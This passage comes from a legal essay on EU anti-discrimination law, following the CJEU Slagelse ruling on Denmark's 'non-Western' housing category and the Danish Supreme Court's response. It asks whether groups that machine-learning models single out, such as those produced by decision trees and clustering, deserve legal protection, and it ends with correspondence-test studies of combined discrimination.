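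Denmark argued that the category depended only on birthplace and citizenship, like the rule in *Jyske Finans*. According to Math, who used to work for a group that supported the tenants, Denmark also pointed out that the category covers 88 per cent of the world's population, who have no common ethnicity.

### The Advocate General's opinion and the judgment

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded in February 2025 that the law directly discriminates on an ethnic criterion (CJEU press release, *AG Ćapeta*, 2025). She answered the argument about 88 per cent by saying that the group's members need not share an ethnicity. According to the case note *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, she thought they were united by the legislature's perception that they lacked the characteristics of "Westerners". She also doubted that integration could justify the law, because stigmatising people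 makes it harder for them to find work and take part in society.

The Court accepted much of this reasoning but did not decide the outcome. It confirmed that neither nationality nor country of birth alone establishes ethnic origin, so each fact in the Danish definition is neutral when taken separately. However, the category rests on a "complex combination" of these facts, which can amount to a distinction based on ethnic origin.

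It also did not matter that the category covers many ethnic origins, because otherwise a state could escape the directive by treating several minorities equally badly. The Court cited *Feryn* (2008), where a Belgian employer had said publicly that he would not hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people of foreign origin, and the Court had treated this as direct discrimination. The category does not have to be precise either, and it can include people with ties to Western countries. Tenants outside the category can also rely on the directive, just as Ms Nikolova could.

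The reasons for the law also matter, because direct discrimination exists if a consideration relating to ethnic origin determined the decision to treat people differently. The Court pointed to the Danish legislative record, which includes a 2013 statement that a high concentration of citizens of a different ethnic origin was a sign that an area needed attention.

To assess whether the treatment was less favourable, the Court compared tenants in transformation areas with tenants in vulnerable areas, which have similar social problems but no compulsory plan. A higher risk of losing one's home can be less favourable treatment, even if the landlord ignores origin when choosing which leases to end. An offensive official label can be a further sign of such treatment.

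The Court left the Danish court to decide whether the category is based on ethnic origin and whether residents are worse off as a result. If the evidence raises a presumption of direct discrimination, the ministry must disprove it. If there is no direct discrimination, the Danish court must still consider indirect discrimination, which also need not affect only one ethnic group.

Denmark could then try to justify the law by its aim of social cohesion. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the national court would have to check whether Denmark pursues that aim consistently, since vulnerable areas without a non-Western majority need no plan. It would also have to weigh the right to respect for the home. The case note adds that, according to the judgment, integration cannot justify measures aimed at EU citizens, who make up most of these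 tenants.

According to the case note, the Court should have defined ethnic origin more clearly, and less deference would have helped the Danish judges. The note also expresses hope that the judgment is a definitive departure from *Jyske Finans*. That seems too optimistic on direct discrimination, because the Court repeated that country of birth alone is not sufficient proof. The judgment does change the law on indirect discrimination, since a claimant no longer has to show that the rule singles out one ethnic group.

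### The Danish Supreme Court's answer

The High Court of Eastern Denmark, which referred the questions, appears not to have decided the Slagelse and Mjølnerparken cases yet. But on 23 November 2026 the Danish Supreme Court (Højesteret) ruled on the same category in a different dispute. According to its notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), using the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity.

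The case came from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør that the government put on its list in 2018. The landlord, Boliggården, adopted a plan in 2019 to get the estate off the list, and in 2020 it told tenants on seven staircases to leave so that it could rebuild their homes. More than 90 households lost their leases. Tenants brought seven cases, lost in the High Court in 2022 and have now lost again.

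The Supreme Court found the criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin, according to *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Even if Boliggården had wanted to reduce the non-Western share to 50 per cent, that would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion itself was lawful. The court also found no information in the case to support a claim of indirect discrimination, according to its summary, quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026). Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*, reports that campaigners were particularly puzzled by the court's remark that the landlord had no data on the residents' nationality or ethnicity.

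The finding on the category probably weakened the tenants' statistical evidence too. The estate was listed because most residents were non-Western, but if "non-Western" is not an ethnic description, that figure shows nothing about ethnic origin. Tenants have little else to cite when their landlord keeps no other records. Companies create the same difficulty when they delete ethnic data before training a model.

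Frederik Waage, a Danish law professor, told Reuters that the EU ruling leaves national courts some leeway and that the Danish court had made full use of it. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, thought the court had looked more at the wording of the law than at its practical effects. The Court of Justice left the classification to Danish judges, so the outcome was formally open to them. But the finding of neutrality is hard to reconcile with a legislative record that explicitly discusses ethnic origin. The High Court could still refer new questions to the Court of Justice in the pending cases, because EU law does not oblige a lower court to follow a superior court's ruling that it considers contrary to EU law.

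### What Slagelse means for a machine-created group

The Danish category resembles a model's output in that it turns several facts about a person into one classification. Suppose that 20 per cent of the transport company's applicants are of Moroccan origin, and that certain postcodes, a foreign school certificate and a phone set to Arabic are each four times as common among them as among the other applicants. The odds that a random applicant is of Moroccan origin are 1 to 4, and each feature multiplies those odds by four if the features are independent of each other within each group. The probability rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent with one feature, 80 per cent with two and 94 per cent with all three.

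If a court examined the features one by one, as in *Jyske Finans*, it might find each neutral. After *Slagelse*, that alone is not enough for the company, because the combination may still be linked to ethnic origin. It is also not enough to show that the model gives lower scores to Turkish and Somali applicants too, or that a few rejected applicants have Dutch parents.

Samira might even benefit from other minorities in the pool. If it contains only 6 applicants of Moroccan origin, 8 of Turkish origin and 6 of Somali origin, none of the three groups is large enough on its own for reliable statistics, but she can argue that the model disadvantages all 20.

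But *Slagelse* does not make every such combination direct discrimination. Lawmakers defined the Danish category entirely by facts about origin and descent, and a public record documents their reasons. A learned model has no such record. If the company removed ethnic data and let the training procedure pick the features, it would say that no consideration relating to ethnic origin determined Samira's score. Samira could reply that the model reproduces the prejudices of the managers whose decisions it was trained on, so their considerations determined her score. No court appears to have ruled on that argument. Indirect discrimination is the safer claim, but it allows the company to justify the model.

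The judgment also leaves the list of grounds closed. People who apply late at night from a particular web browser gain nothing from it unless their habits correlate with ethnic origin or another listed ground. The judgment also does not change the law on combinations of listed grounds, because the Danish case concerned only ethnic origin. *Parris* still governs a combination of ethnic origin and sex.

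National courts are a further obstacle. The Danish Supreme Court judged this category neutral even though it had a published definition and an extensive political history. A claimant who had only a score would have much less evidence to persuade a similar court.

### Article 21 of the Charter and private companies

The open list in Article 21 of the Charter seems the obvious legal basis for protecting groups without a listed ground. Article 21 binds private parties in some disputes. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman without a religious affiliation had applied for a job with a German Protestant organisation. The Court held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination alone gave her a right against a private employer, and that national courts must set aside conflicting national law if necessary.

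But the right applies only in a field that EU law covers. Egenberger's case was in such a field because the Employment Equality Directive covers religion at work. In Kaltoft, the Court held that EU law did not govern a dismissal because of obesity, so the Charter did not apply. In practice, a claimant who needs the Charter's open list because no directive names her ground will often be unable to use it for the same reason.

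States have less room to avoid equality claims from groups outside the list. *Milkova* (2017) concerned a Bulgarian law that gave disabled employees, but not disabled civil servants, extra protection from dismissal. The type of employment contract is not a protected ground, but the Court still applied the general guarantee of equality in Article 20 of the Charter, because Bulgaria was implementing EU law when it used an option in the directive to help disabled workers.

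EU law could still cover a private company's model by another route, such as the data protection rules the Court applied to credit scoring in *SCHUFA* (2023). Article 21 might then influence how judges interpret those rules. It is much less certain that someone could win compensation from a company under Article 21 alone for discrimination on an unlisted ground.

### "Other status" in Strasbourg

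The European Court of Human Rights applies an open list of protected grounds and has read it broadly. In *Kjeldsen* (1976) it described a status as a personal characteristic that distinguishes people or groups. It has since accepted military rank, HIV infection and country of residence. In *Clift v the United Kingdom* (2010), a case about early release rules, it accepted the length of a prisoner's sentence as a status and held that a status need not be innate or exist independently of the treatment complained of. This last point could help members of a machine-created group, who may have nothing in common except how a model scores them.

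Not every difference in treatment is covered. In *Magee v the United Kingdom* (2000), a suspect in Northern Ireland had fewer rights than he would have had in England, but the Court attributed the difference to where the police had detained him, which was not a personal characteristic. A browser or a house number might or might not count as one, because it belongs to an identifiable person but describes her less than a prison sentence describes a prisoner.

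A claimant whose status the Court recognises can still lose, because the Court examines some grounds much more strictly than others. A government needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently by sex or sexual orientation, but it has more freedom elsewhere, particularly in economic and social policy. In *Carson v the United Kingdom* (2010), pensioners living abroad established that country of residence was a status, but they lost because the Court did not consider their situation comparable with that of pensioners in Britain.

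Applicants can bring cases only against states, but the Convention sometimes affects private employers indirectly. In *I.B. v Greece* (2013), a company dismissed a man with HIV after his colleagues demanded it, and Greece's highest civil court upheld the dismissal. The Strasbourg court found that Greece had breached Article 14 together with the right to private life, because its courts had failed to protect him. Someone rejected by a company's model could try the same argument, but she would first have to lose in the national courts and then show that the rejection seriously affected her private life.

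Protocol No. 12 to the Convention lets people challenge discrimination without connecting it to another Convention right. About ten EU states, including the Netherlands, have ratified it. It covers any right set out in national law and forbids discrimination by any public authority, so it would be more useful against a Dutch benefits office that scored claimants than against the company that rejected Samira.

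## How models create groups, and the arguments for protecting them

Danish officials defined "non-Western" in writing, so the tenants in Slagelse at least knew which category they were challenging. A machine-learning model can single out a group that nobody has defined, as the following invented example shows.

### Three questions about a loan

A bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 54 of which the borrowers failed to repay. To predict who will fail in future, it trains a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. The training procedure tries every available question on the past borrowers and keeps the one that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. It then repeats the search inside each of the two groups that the question has produced. Suppose it settles on these questions:

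1. Has the applicant moved home in the past two years? Of the 600 borrowers who had not, 24 failed to repay (4 per cent). Of the 400 who had, 30 failed (7.5 per cent).
2. Among those 400, did the applicant fill in the form after 10 p.m.? Of the 280 who had not, 14 failed (5 per cent). Of the 120 who had, 16 failed (13 per cent).
3. Among those 120, did the applicant use a particular web browser? Of the 80 who had not, 4 failed (5 per cent). Of the 40 who had, 12 failed (30 per cent).

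A common way to score a question is to compute 2p(1 − p) for each group, where p is the share of people who failed to repay. The result is roughly the chance that two borrowers drawn at random from the group had different outcomes. For the 120 recent movers who applied late, it is 2 × 0.133 × 0.867 = 0.231. Splitting them by browser gives 0.095 for the 80 and 0.42 for the 40. Their average, weighted by size, is 0.203, which is lower than 0.231, so the procedure keeps the question. The procedure does not require a reason why a browser would affect repayment, and with hundreds of features to try, it will sometimes find one that separates the borrowers by luck.

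The bank turns down anyone whose group had a failure rate above 10 per cent. If 1,000 new applicants resemble the old borrowers, the results look like this:

| New applicants | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent movers | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| People who applied after 10 p.m. | 300 | 260 (87%) |
| Users of the browser | 250 | 210 (84%) |
| People with all three features | 40 | 0 (0%) |
| Everyone else | 960 | 960 (100%) |

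Someone who checked the features one at a time would find nothing alarming. Nobody at the bank selected the 40 people or has a name for them, and about 28 of them would have repaid.

A year later the bank takes over a rival and retrains the tree on both firms' records. The rival had lent to 160 people with the same three features, and only 6 of them had failed to repay. In the combined records, 18 of 200 such borrowers failed to repay, or 9 per cent, which is below the cut-off. A woman whom the bank refused in March would get the loan in April with identical answers. Without the takeover, the group might have lasted for years, because the bank lends nothing to its members and so never collects the repayments that could show that the model was wrong.

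Clustering, a method that sorts people by similarity without any record of outcomes, can shift in the same way. Suppose a web shop divides its customers into two sets and sends better offers to the frequent visitors. One standard method chooses two centres that minimise the total squared distance between each customer and the nearer centre. Six customers visited the site 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 times last month. The centres are 2 and 9, and the line between the sets falls at 5.5 visits. Then three new customers arrive who visit 20, 21 and 22 times. The best division now puts all six old customers in one set and the newcomers in the other, so the customers with 8, 9 and 10 visits lose their offers although their habits have not changed.

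Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) divides the groups that models create into those that people can at least describe, such as dog owners, video gamers or "sad teens", and those that nobody can. Some groups cannot be described because they are based on features with no human meaning, such as pixels or mouse movements. Familiar features can also produce groups that nobody can describe. For example, researchers have clustered social media users by how often they use certain words. Everyone knows the words, but the boundaries between the clusters match no distinction that people normally make.

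### One ground, a combination or none

How the law can help the 40 rejected applicants depends on who they are. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 400 women and 200 people of Moroccan origin, 60 of whom are women. The bank records neither sex nor origin. The table gives three possible make-ups of the rejected group.

| | All applicants | Rejected, version A | Rejected, version B | Rejected, version C |
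|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of Moroccan origin | 60 | 10 | 36 | 2 |
| Men of Moroccan origin | 140 | 24 | 1 | 6 |
| Other women | 340 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Other men | 460 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In version A the bank rejects 17 per cent of applicants of Moroccan origin and fewer than 1 per cent of the others. The group is a proxy for one listed ground, the situation the law handles best. The applicants can claim indirect discrimination, and since *Slagelse* a court may consider the features in combination. The bank would then have to justify its model.

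In version B it rejects 60 per cent of the women of Moroccan origin and hardly anyone else, so the group is a proxy for a combination of grounds. It accepts 91 per cent of all women against 99.5 per cent of men, and 81.5 per cent of people of Moroccan origin against 99.6 per cent of the rest. Both results satisfy the American 80 per cent rule of thumb. European courts have no fixed threshold, and one might find the gap by origin large enough to decide the case on ethnic origin alone. If it considered both gaps too small, *Parris* would be an obstacle to the women's claim.

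In version C the bank rejects exactly 4 per cent of women, of men, of people of Moroccan origin and of everyone else. No listed ground explains the rejections, and the claim fails because the list is closed, as it did in *Kaltoft*.

The law therefore has two separate gaps. If the Court of Justice overruled *Parris*, the women in version B would have a claim, but the people in version C would still have none. Judges could close the first gap just by combining grounds that legislators have already chosen. To close the second, someone would have to decide which new reasons for treating people differently are wrong.

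Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrate the second gap with the car drivers from their proxy example. An electricity company notices that 5 per cent of these drivers disappear, leaving unpaid bills that average €1,000. It asks everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit and asks their neighbours for €100. The expected loss is €50 per customer in the group, so the deposit is 20 times as high. If most of the group have dark skin, as in the proxy example, its members can require the company to justify the deposit. If the group has the same make-up as the whole country, its members pay the same deposit but EU equality law does not protect them.

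The second version is far-fetched, as its inventors admit, and they stress that the two kinds of group overlap in real life. Wachter thinks that people can rarely link such a group to a protected ground in practice. The two views are compatible because almost every feature in a large dataset correlates a little with sex or ethnic origin, so a perfectly neutral group hardly ever occurs, but a slight correlation does not amount to a "particular disadvantage" in court. Many real disputes would probably fall between versions A and C, where the figures favour one side but are not decisive.

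### Unfairness without a listed ground

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe three ways in which an unexplained distinction can be unfair, though nobody in this debate argues that every such distinction is. It may deepen existing inequality, as when an American online shop charged people in the countryside more because they had few other shops nearby. Rural Americans are poorer on average than city dwellers, so poorer customers tended to pay more. It may depend on something that seems irrelevant, as when an insurer charges more because of a house number. And it may be wrong about the individual, as it is for the 95 per cent of customers charged the high deposit who would never have left a bill unpaid.

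In *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, Mann and Matzner (2020) use the term "emergent discrimination" for disadvantages that arise when a model combines features that look harmless individually. They argue that privacy law cannot deal with it, because a company can build a group model from data about some people and use it to refuse others who have disclosed very little. They draw on intersectional theory and see more promise in anti-discrimination law, provided that it takes account of patterns with "little or no intuitive meaning to human practice". The comparison with intersectionality fits the mechanism, since a combination of features can produce a disadvantage that no single feature does. It fits the people affected less well, because those who recently moved and use the same browser do not share a history of exclusion, as Black women at General Motors did.

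Such a history could develop later, though. *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* (Xenidis, 2021) gives the example of an insurer that scores customers by their exercise, diet and sleep. People with low scores pay more, have less money left, and live in ways that lower their next score. Someone who can only afford a home far from work, for instance, may spend time commuting that others spend on sport. Over the years, the scores could create a new social class. Xenidis presents this as a risk, not as something researchers have measured, but it explains why a legislature might want to protect a group before it has a long record of suffering.

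She also points out that any proposal needs a standard from outside the law for deciding which new groups deserve protection. In law, discrimination is whatever the law defines as discrimination, so the existing definition cannot be used to choose them.

### Artificial immutability

Wachter looks for such a standard in the theories behind equality law. She tries three routes and concludes that none leads to protection for machine-created groups.

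One way to argue for protecting the groups that models create is to compare them with the groups that legislatures already protect. Scholars disagree about what those protected groups have in common. Many point out that people cannot change the characteristic that defines the group. But people cannot change their age either, and a minimum working age is widely accepted, while the law protects religion even though people can convert. Owning a dog, which a model might use to group people, is neither unchangeable nor a fundamental choice. Others say that protected characteristics are irrelevant to the decision being made, but a machine-learning model can make almost any characteristic relevant. If people who like the colour green repay more loans, a test of relevance would let a bank prefer them.

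Another suggested criterion for protecting a group is a history of oppression or stigma. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan, whom Wachter follows on several points, does not insist on history but does require a disadvantage that is lasting, substantial and usually present in more than one area of life. The loan group would not qualify, because it disappeared when the model was first retrained. Most writers also require "social saliency", meaning that membership matters in people's dealings with each other across many settings. Users of a particular browser would not meet this requirement, because few people treat a stranger differently when they find out which browser she uses. There are exceptions to the requirement, such as an American statute that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, although people with a genetic predisposition were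 never a recognised social group.

Wachter's next route starts from what makes discrimination wrong. Most theories involve some form of contempt, such as demeaning people or treating them as inferior. A bank that turns down users of a particular browser does not look down on them, and usually does not know that it is treating them differently. The remaining route starts from the purpose of the law, which many writers see as closing the gap between disadvantaged groups and better-treated ones. That gap is unclear if nobody can say who belongs to the group or with whom to compare it.

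Wachter finds that these theories share a concern that equality law should let people plan their lives and gain access to education, work, housing and credit. She argues that this requires decision criteria that are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and empirically coherent, meaning that they have a proven or at least an intuitive connection with the decision. School grades come fairly close to meeting these requirements. Pupils know years in advance that universities look at grades, they can work for better ones, and the link with later study is plausible, although grading has biases.

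A machine-created group often fails on all four counts. Its members can then no more influence the outcome than change their age. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and gives five sources of it.

| Source | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The company does not reveal its data or criteria | The bank does not disclose that the browser counts |
| Vagueness | The information is too general to act on | The bank mentions "online behaviour" without saying which behaviour is good |
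| Instability | The criteria change unpredictably | The browser counts in March but not in April |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The company records things that people do not control or notice | The website logs the hour and the browser automatically |
| Lack of a social concept | Society has no idea or word for the group | Nobody recognises late-applying recent movers with one browser as a group |

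She argues that transparency alone would not be enough, because a job applicant who learns that software tracks her eye movements still cannot control them. She therefore combines the theory with a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed earlier with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a model for an important decision, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for that decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

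A court that expects group members to know each other would reject the loan applicants' claim because they do not, whereas Wachter treats their ignorance as part of the harm. Her theory also does not require a comparison group that was treated better. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris who heard her present the theory in 2022, notes that it puts individual autonomy ahead of equal outcomes. Under that approach, an applicant's type of browser may accurately explain why a loan was refused without being a valid reason to refuse it.

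Control is a difficult test to apply, however. An applicant who knew that the bank considered her browser could switch in a minute, so disclosure would solve most of her problem. The bank has a motive for secrecy, because bad risks could switch too and it would lose its prediction. Disclosure would not help people judged on their eye movements, which they cannot control. Many sensible criteria are also outside people's control, and Wachter accepts some of them, such as good eyesight for pilots and intelligence for university admission. She says that her theory does not decide when a company may use an immutable characteristic. The hard cases would therefore be decided under the right to reasonable inferences, which would give people much the same protection without the new concept.

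### Open grounds and open exemptions

A legislature could also leave the theory to the courts and change the list of protected grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius classify equality laws by the grounds they cover and the exemptions they allow. They call a list with examples, such as the one in Article 14 of the Convention, "semi-closed", because the examples limit what judges may add. They call a clause "fully open" only if it names no grounds.

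| Grounds | Exemptions | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Closed list | EU directives, direct discrimination |
| Closed list | General justification | EU directives, indirect discrimination |
| Closed list | General justification, with examples | Employment Equality Directive, age |
| Open list (examples given) | General justification | Article 14 of the Convention, Article 21 of the Charter |
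| No grounds named | General justification | Article 20 of the Charter |

In their view, a closed list of grounds offers certainty and a democratic choice of grounds. It also publicly condemns certain kinds of treatment and spares courts trivial disputes, for instance about slightly different taxes on different cars. But a closed list of exemptions encourages evasion. In 1998 the Dutch Equal Treatment Commission had to judge a rule that barred sexually active gay men from giving blood. The statute had no exemption for public health, so the Commission decided that the rule was about sexual behaviour and treated it as indirect discrimination, which the blood bank could justify. Closed exemptions also cope badly with combined grounds. A religious employer may sometimes insist on staff of its own faith, but the legislature may never have considered whether that exemption should cover refusing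 to hire a lesbian Muslim.

For equality law in general, the two authors would combine an open list of grounds with a set of example exemptions. For decisions by algorithms, they would keep the open list but replace the exemptions with a general justification. Software can set prices, select job applicants, direct police patrols and help to diagnose illnesses, and they think no legislature could write useful example exemptions for all of these uses. A company would have to justify a distinction much as it now justifies indirect discrimination, and courts would be stricter the more the distinction resembled a listed ground.

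Under this system, a refused loan applicant would not need to show that her browser is linked to ethnic origin. She could ask the bank to justify the model, and the bank would cite the 30 per cent failure rate. A court might accept that, or it might ask why the bank did not look at her payslip, since most of the group would have repaid. Over time, courts could also require very strong reasons for unequal treatment based on poverty.

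Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would keep the existing directives and add a general non-discrimination clause, preferably in a national constitution or statute that people can enforce against companies as well as public bodies. They oppose a separate equality law for AI. Their clause could cover both intersectional discrimination and discrimination against groups that models create, since a court would no longer have to decide whether a combination of grounds counts as a protected ground.

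### Stretching the directives

New equality legislation is slow to pass, so Xenidis asks how far judges could extend protection under the existing texts. For combined grounds, she relies on the recitals about "multiple discrimination", which courts could read as covering any combination, not only those involving women. This reading would also help with proof, because a claimant could raise a presumption of discrimination with figures for her own subgroup. Recitals are not binding, but since she wrote, the Pay Transparency Directive has given courts a firmer basis, at least for sex and pay.

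Her suggestions for proxies build on judgments in which protection does not depend on the victim's own identity. In *Accept* (2013), a case about a footballer's presumed homosexuality, nobody had to establish his orientation. By analogy, if a model labels a job seeker as disabled and lowers her score as a result, she has suffered direct discrimination even if the label is wrong. Discrimination by association would cover a man whom a shop charges more because his searches suggest that his partner is pregnant. In *Feryn* and *Rete Lenford*, the Court found that employers' public statements were discriminatory even though no victim had been identified, so an association might challenge a system that keeps showing certain job advertisements mainly to men.

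Judges could go further by reading the grounds more broadly. Xenidis borrows Schiek's idea of treating race, gender and disability as centres with other characteristics in orbit around them, so that a claim need not fall exactly at a centre. The Court of Justice has since moved some way in this direction for ethnic origin in *Slagelse*.

All of this helps only groups with some connection to a listed ground. For the rest, Xenidis turns to Article 21 of the Charter and to the general principle of equality, which the Court applied between private parties in *Mangold* (2005) before the deadline for implementing the relevant directive had passed. The European Court of Human Rights offers a model, since it has extended protection to groups it considers vulnerable in a particular context, such as prisoners and asylum seekers. But the Court of Justice would have to abandon its position in *Chacón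 Navas* and *Kaltoft*, and the Charter would still apply only within the scope of EU law. This route seems the least likely to succeed for people like those in version C of the loan example.

### Poverty as a protected ground

Adding one new ground to the list would be a more modest step. In October 2026 Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published a paper on whether EU law should protect socio-economic status. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026), they are concerned about automated pricing that charges poorer people more, and about governments that use software to look for welfare fraud rather than tax avoidance by the rich. They set out the arguments for and against a ban and draft an example with exceptions.

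Wachter counts "poor people" among the groups that algorithms use, but by her own tests they have little in common with users of a particular browser. Poverty often lasts, affects most areas of life and carries a widely recognised stigma. Quebec already protects "social condition", and the EU Charter mentions property and social origin, so a legislature could add poverty as a protected ground without a new theory of harm.

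Choosing the exceptions is difficult. A bank has to consider whether an applicant can afford the repayments, and a landlord has a similar interest in whether a tenant can afford the rent. A ban that exempted every decision based on ability to pay would achieve little in lending, while a strict one would force banks to make loans they don't expect to be repaid. The ban seems better suited to cases like the American online shop, where the higher price had nothing to do with the cost of serving poorer customers.

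Such a ground would also make some unlisted groups proxies for a listed one. The recent movers who apply late could claim indirect discrimination if they are mostly shift workers in short-term rented flats, but they would gain no protection if they are a cross-section of rich and poor.

### Rules, reasons and scale

Any rule divides people into groups, even one written by a person, such as a minimum income of €2,000 a month. With only 20 yes-or-no features, a model can distinguish 2²⁰ groups, more than a million, and most of them will contain nobody or a single person. If the law required equal results for every group, no bank could lend. This is a decisive objection to treating every machine-created group as a protected ground like sex. It has less force against the proposal by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who would allow any distinction for which the company has a good enough reason.

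A deeper objection is that equality law forbids particular reasons and does not promise fairness in general. On this view, an employer who hires by star sign is foolish but wrongs nobody. Wachter quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who denied that people owe each other "an across-the-board duty to be rational". Public authorities do have to avoid arbitrary decisions, but private companies have traditionally had more freedom. Extending the law could also weaken its message, since part of its force comes from condemning racism and sexism by name, and a broader statute might treat browser choice in the same way.

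The best reply concerns scale. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Wachter cites, accept that an isolated arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem, but think that systematic exclusion requires a justification. Someone rejected by one arbitrary employer can apply to another, but a widely used model may lead many employers to reject them. Suppose 100,000 people apply to three banks, and each bank rejects 4 per cent of them for unrelated reasons. All three would reject about 6 people. If the banks used the same model and data, all three would reject the same 4,000.

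That argument justifies some control of powerful models, but it does not show that the control belongs in equality law. A duty to give reasons, or supervision of companies that supply a whole market, might fit the problem better. Equality law would still have advantages that other rules often lack, such as a shifted burden of proof and public bodies that help claimants.

### Unknown members and changing groups

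Equality law does not require members of a protected group to be aware of each other. Khaitan points out that protected groups need no shared identity, history or culture, which age groups, for example, rarely have. *Feryn* also let an organisation bring a claim with no individual victim. In practice, though, people seldom sue over a group they do not know exists. An open list of protected grounds would not change this, because a loan applicant receives the same short refusal whether the list is open or closed. Any reform would therefore have to include a right to information.

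The instability of these groups causes different problems. Khaitan's requirement of a lasting disadvantage makes sense for groups that persist, but the loan group lasted a year. A court can still judge the model that the bank used on the day of the refusal if the bank kept a copy, just as it can judge a pay rule that an employer has since abolished. After retraining, an order to stop rejecting the group would be pointless, but compensating the refused applicant would still make sense.

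An individual can also suffer a lasting disadvantage without belonging to a lasting group. Someone with an unusual mix of features may fall into one badly predicted group this year and another next year. Wachter's theory, which starts from the individual's lack of control, would cover that harm, but a claim that depended on one fixed group would not. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that members of minorities may face this harm more often because models have less data about them.

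### The cost in legal certainty

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that their system would give companies less certainty, and the loss may be larger than they suggest. They reject a clause with no named grounds partly because companies might have to justify every distinction that an algorithm makes. Yet their own proposal also requires an organisation to have a reasonable justification for all such distinctions. Judges could use the examples in the list to decide how strict to be, and companies could use them to see which grounds to avoid, but companies still would not know which distinctions are safe.

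Supporters of protecting these groups can fairly argue that current law is less certain than it looks, because its grounds and thresholds are undefined. The Dutch blood donation case also shows what happens when a closed set of exemptions omits something important.

Legislators could reduce the burden by limiting the duty to decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and similar goods, which matter most to Wachter's argument about planning a life. The duty would then not cover ordinary web-shop discounts. But until a court ruled, the bank still would not know whether 12 bad loans among 40 past borrowers justified refusing the next 40.

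## Experiments and surveys on combined and unlisted groups

None of the 40 people whom the bank refused could have discovered the pattern alone, because each saw only her own refusal. Researchers, however, can send an employer or a program many applications that are identical except for one detail, and count the replies. Economists call this a correspondence test.

Testing a combination of two characteristics takes four kinds of applicant: one with neither characteristic, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Call their success rates r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₁₂. If the two effects simply add up, then

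r₁₂ = r₁ + r₂ − r₀

Statisticians call any departure from this sum an interaction. An interaction of zero corresponds to additive discrimination, and a large one is the closest statistical equivalent of intersectional discrimination. Many well-known studies omit one of the four applicants, so readers cannot calculate the interaction.

### A Turkish name and a headscarf

The German experiment that Howard found hard to classify is one of these. For *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves* (2016), Weichselbaumer spent about a year answering advertisements for secretaries, accountants and chief accountants in seven German cities. She sent 1,474 applications from an invented single 27-year-old, named either Sandra Bauer or Meryem Öztürk, who had gone to school and trained in Germany. German applications usually include a photograph, so she could use pictures of the same woman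 with and without a headscarf. She sent each firm only one application, because personnel managers in Germany know about such tests and might have noticed two matching files.

| Applicant | Applications sent | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|
| German name, no headscarf | 474 | 18.8% |
| Turkish name, no headscarf | 498 | 13.5% |
| Turkish name, headscarf | 502 | 4.2% |

Öztürk with a headscarf had to apply 4.5 times as often as Bauer to get the same number of positive replies. The figure was 3.5 for secretaries and 7.6 for chief accountants, so the penalty was greater in the better jobs. The headscarf also had a more consistent effect than the name. Öztürk without a headscarf did slightly better than Bauer in Hamburg. With a headscarf, she did much worse than Bauer in every city except Dresden, where Weichselbaumer found only 21 suitable jobs.

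Weichselbaumer also attached a good but not glowing reference letter to about a third of the applications, to see whether employers were guessing at the applicant's personality. The letter did little for Öztürk's chances, but it lowered Bauer's by about 7 percentage points. Weichselbaumer suggests that employers had assumed the best about the German-named applicant and lowered their opinion when they read a merely good letter.

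The experiment cannot show whether the effects of a Turkish name and a headscarf are additive or intersectional, because it had no applicant with a German name and a headscarf. Weichselbaumer left her out because few such women exist in Germany, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what Turkish women face. If she had received positive replies from 9.5 per cent of firms, the two effects would add up exactly (13.5 + 9.5 − 18.8 = 4.2). A higher rate would mean that the headscarf harms a woman with a Turkish name more than one with a German name.

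Adding a fourth applicant, a German-named woman in a headscarf, might not have settled the argument, because the answer depends on whether one measures the harm in percentage points or in proportions. The headscarf cut Öztürk's rate by 69 per cent, and the same proportional cut would leave Bauer at 5.8 per cent. If the fourth applicant had got 7 per cent, the combination would be less harmful than the sum of its parts in percentage points, but more harmful than their product in proportions. Chance would also have made the result uncertain. With 500 applications for the fourth woman too, the margin of error on the interaction would have been between 5 and 6 percentage points either way.

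A Turkish name may lead an employer to assume that the applicant is Muslim, so the first gap could include some religious discrimination. All the applicants were women, so the experiment cannot show the effect of sex. The title of Weichselbaumer's journal version, *Multiple Discrimination against Female Immigrants Wearing Headscarves* (2020), is fair as long as "multiple" is the umbrella term.

An applicant in a headscarf could probably win in court on the ground of religion alone. A comparison by ethnic origin would help her less, because it would pool her results with those of the Turkish-named applicant without a headscarf. Together the two received 88 positive replies from 1,000 applications, or 8.8 per cent. That figure overstates the disadvantage of the woman without a headscarf and understates that of the woman with one by about a third.

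*Discrimination Unveiled* (Fernández-Reino, Di Stasio and Veit, 2023) distinguished hostility to Muslims in general from hostility to a visible religious practice. In Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, it compared applicants who signalled their religion by volunteering at a Muslim community centre with applicants who signalled it by wearing a headscarf.

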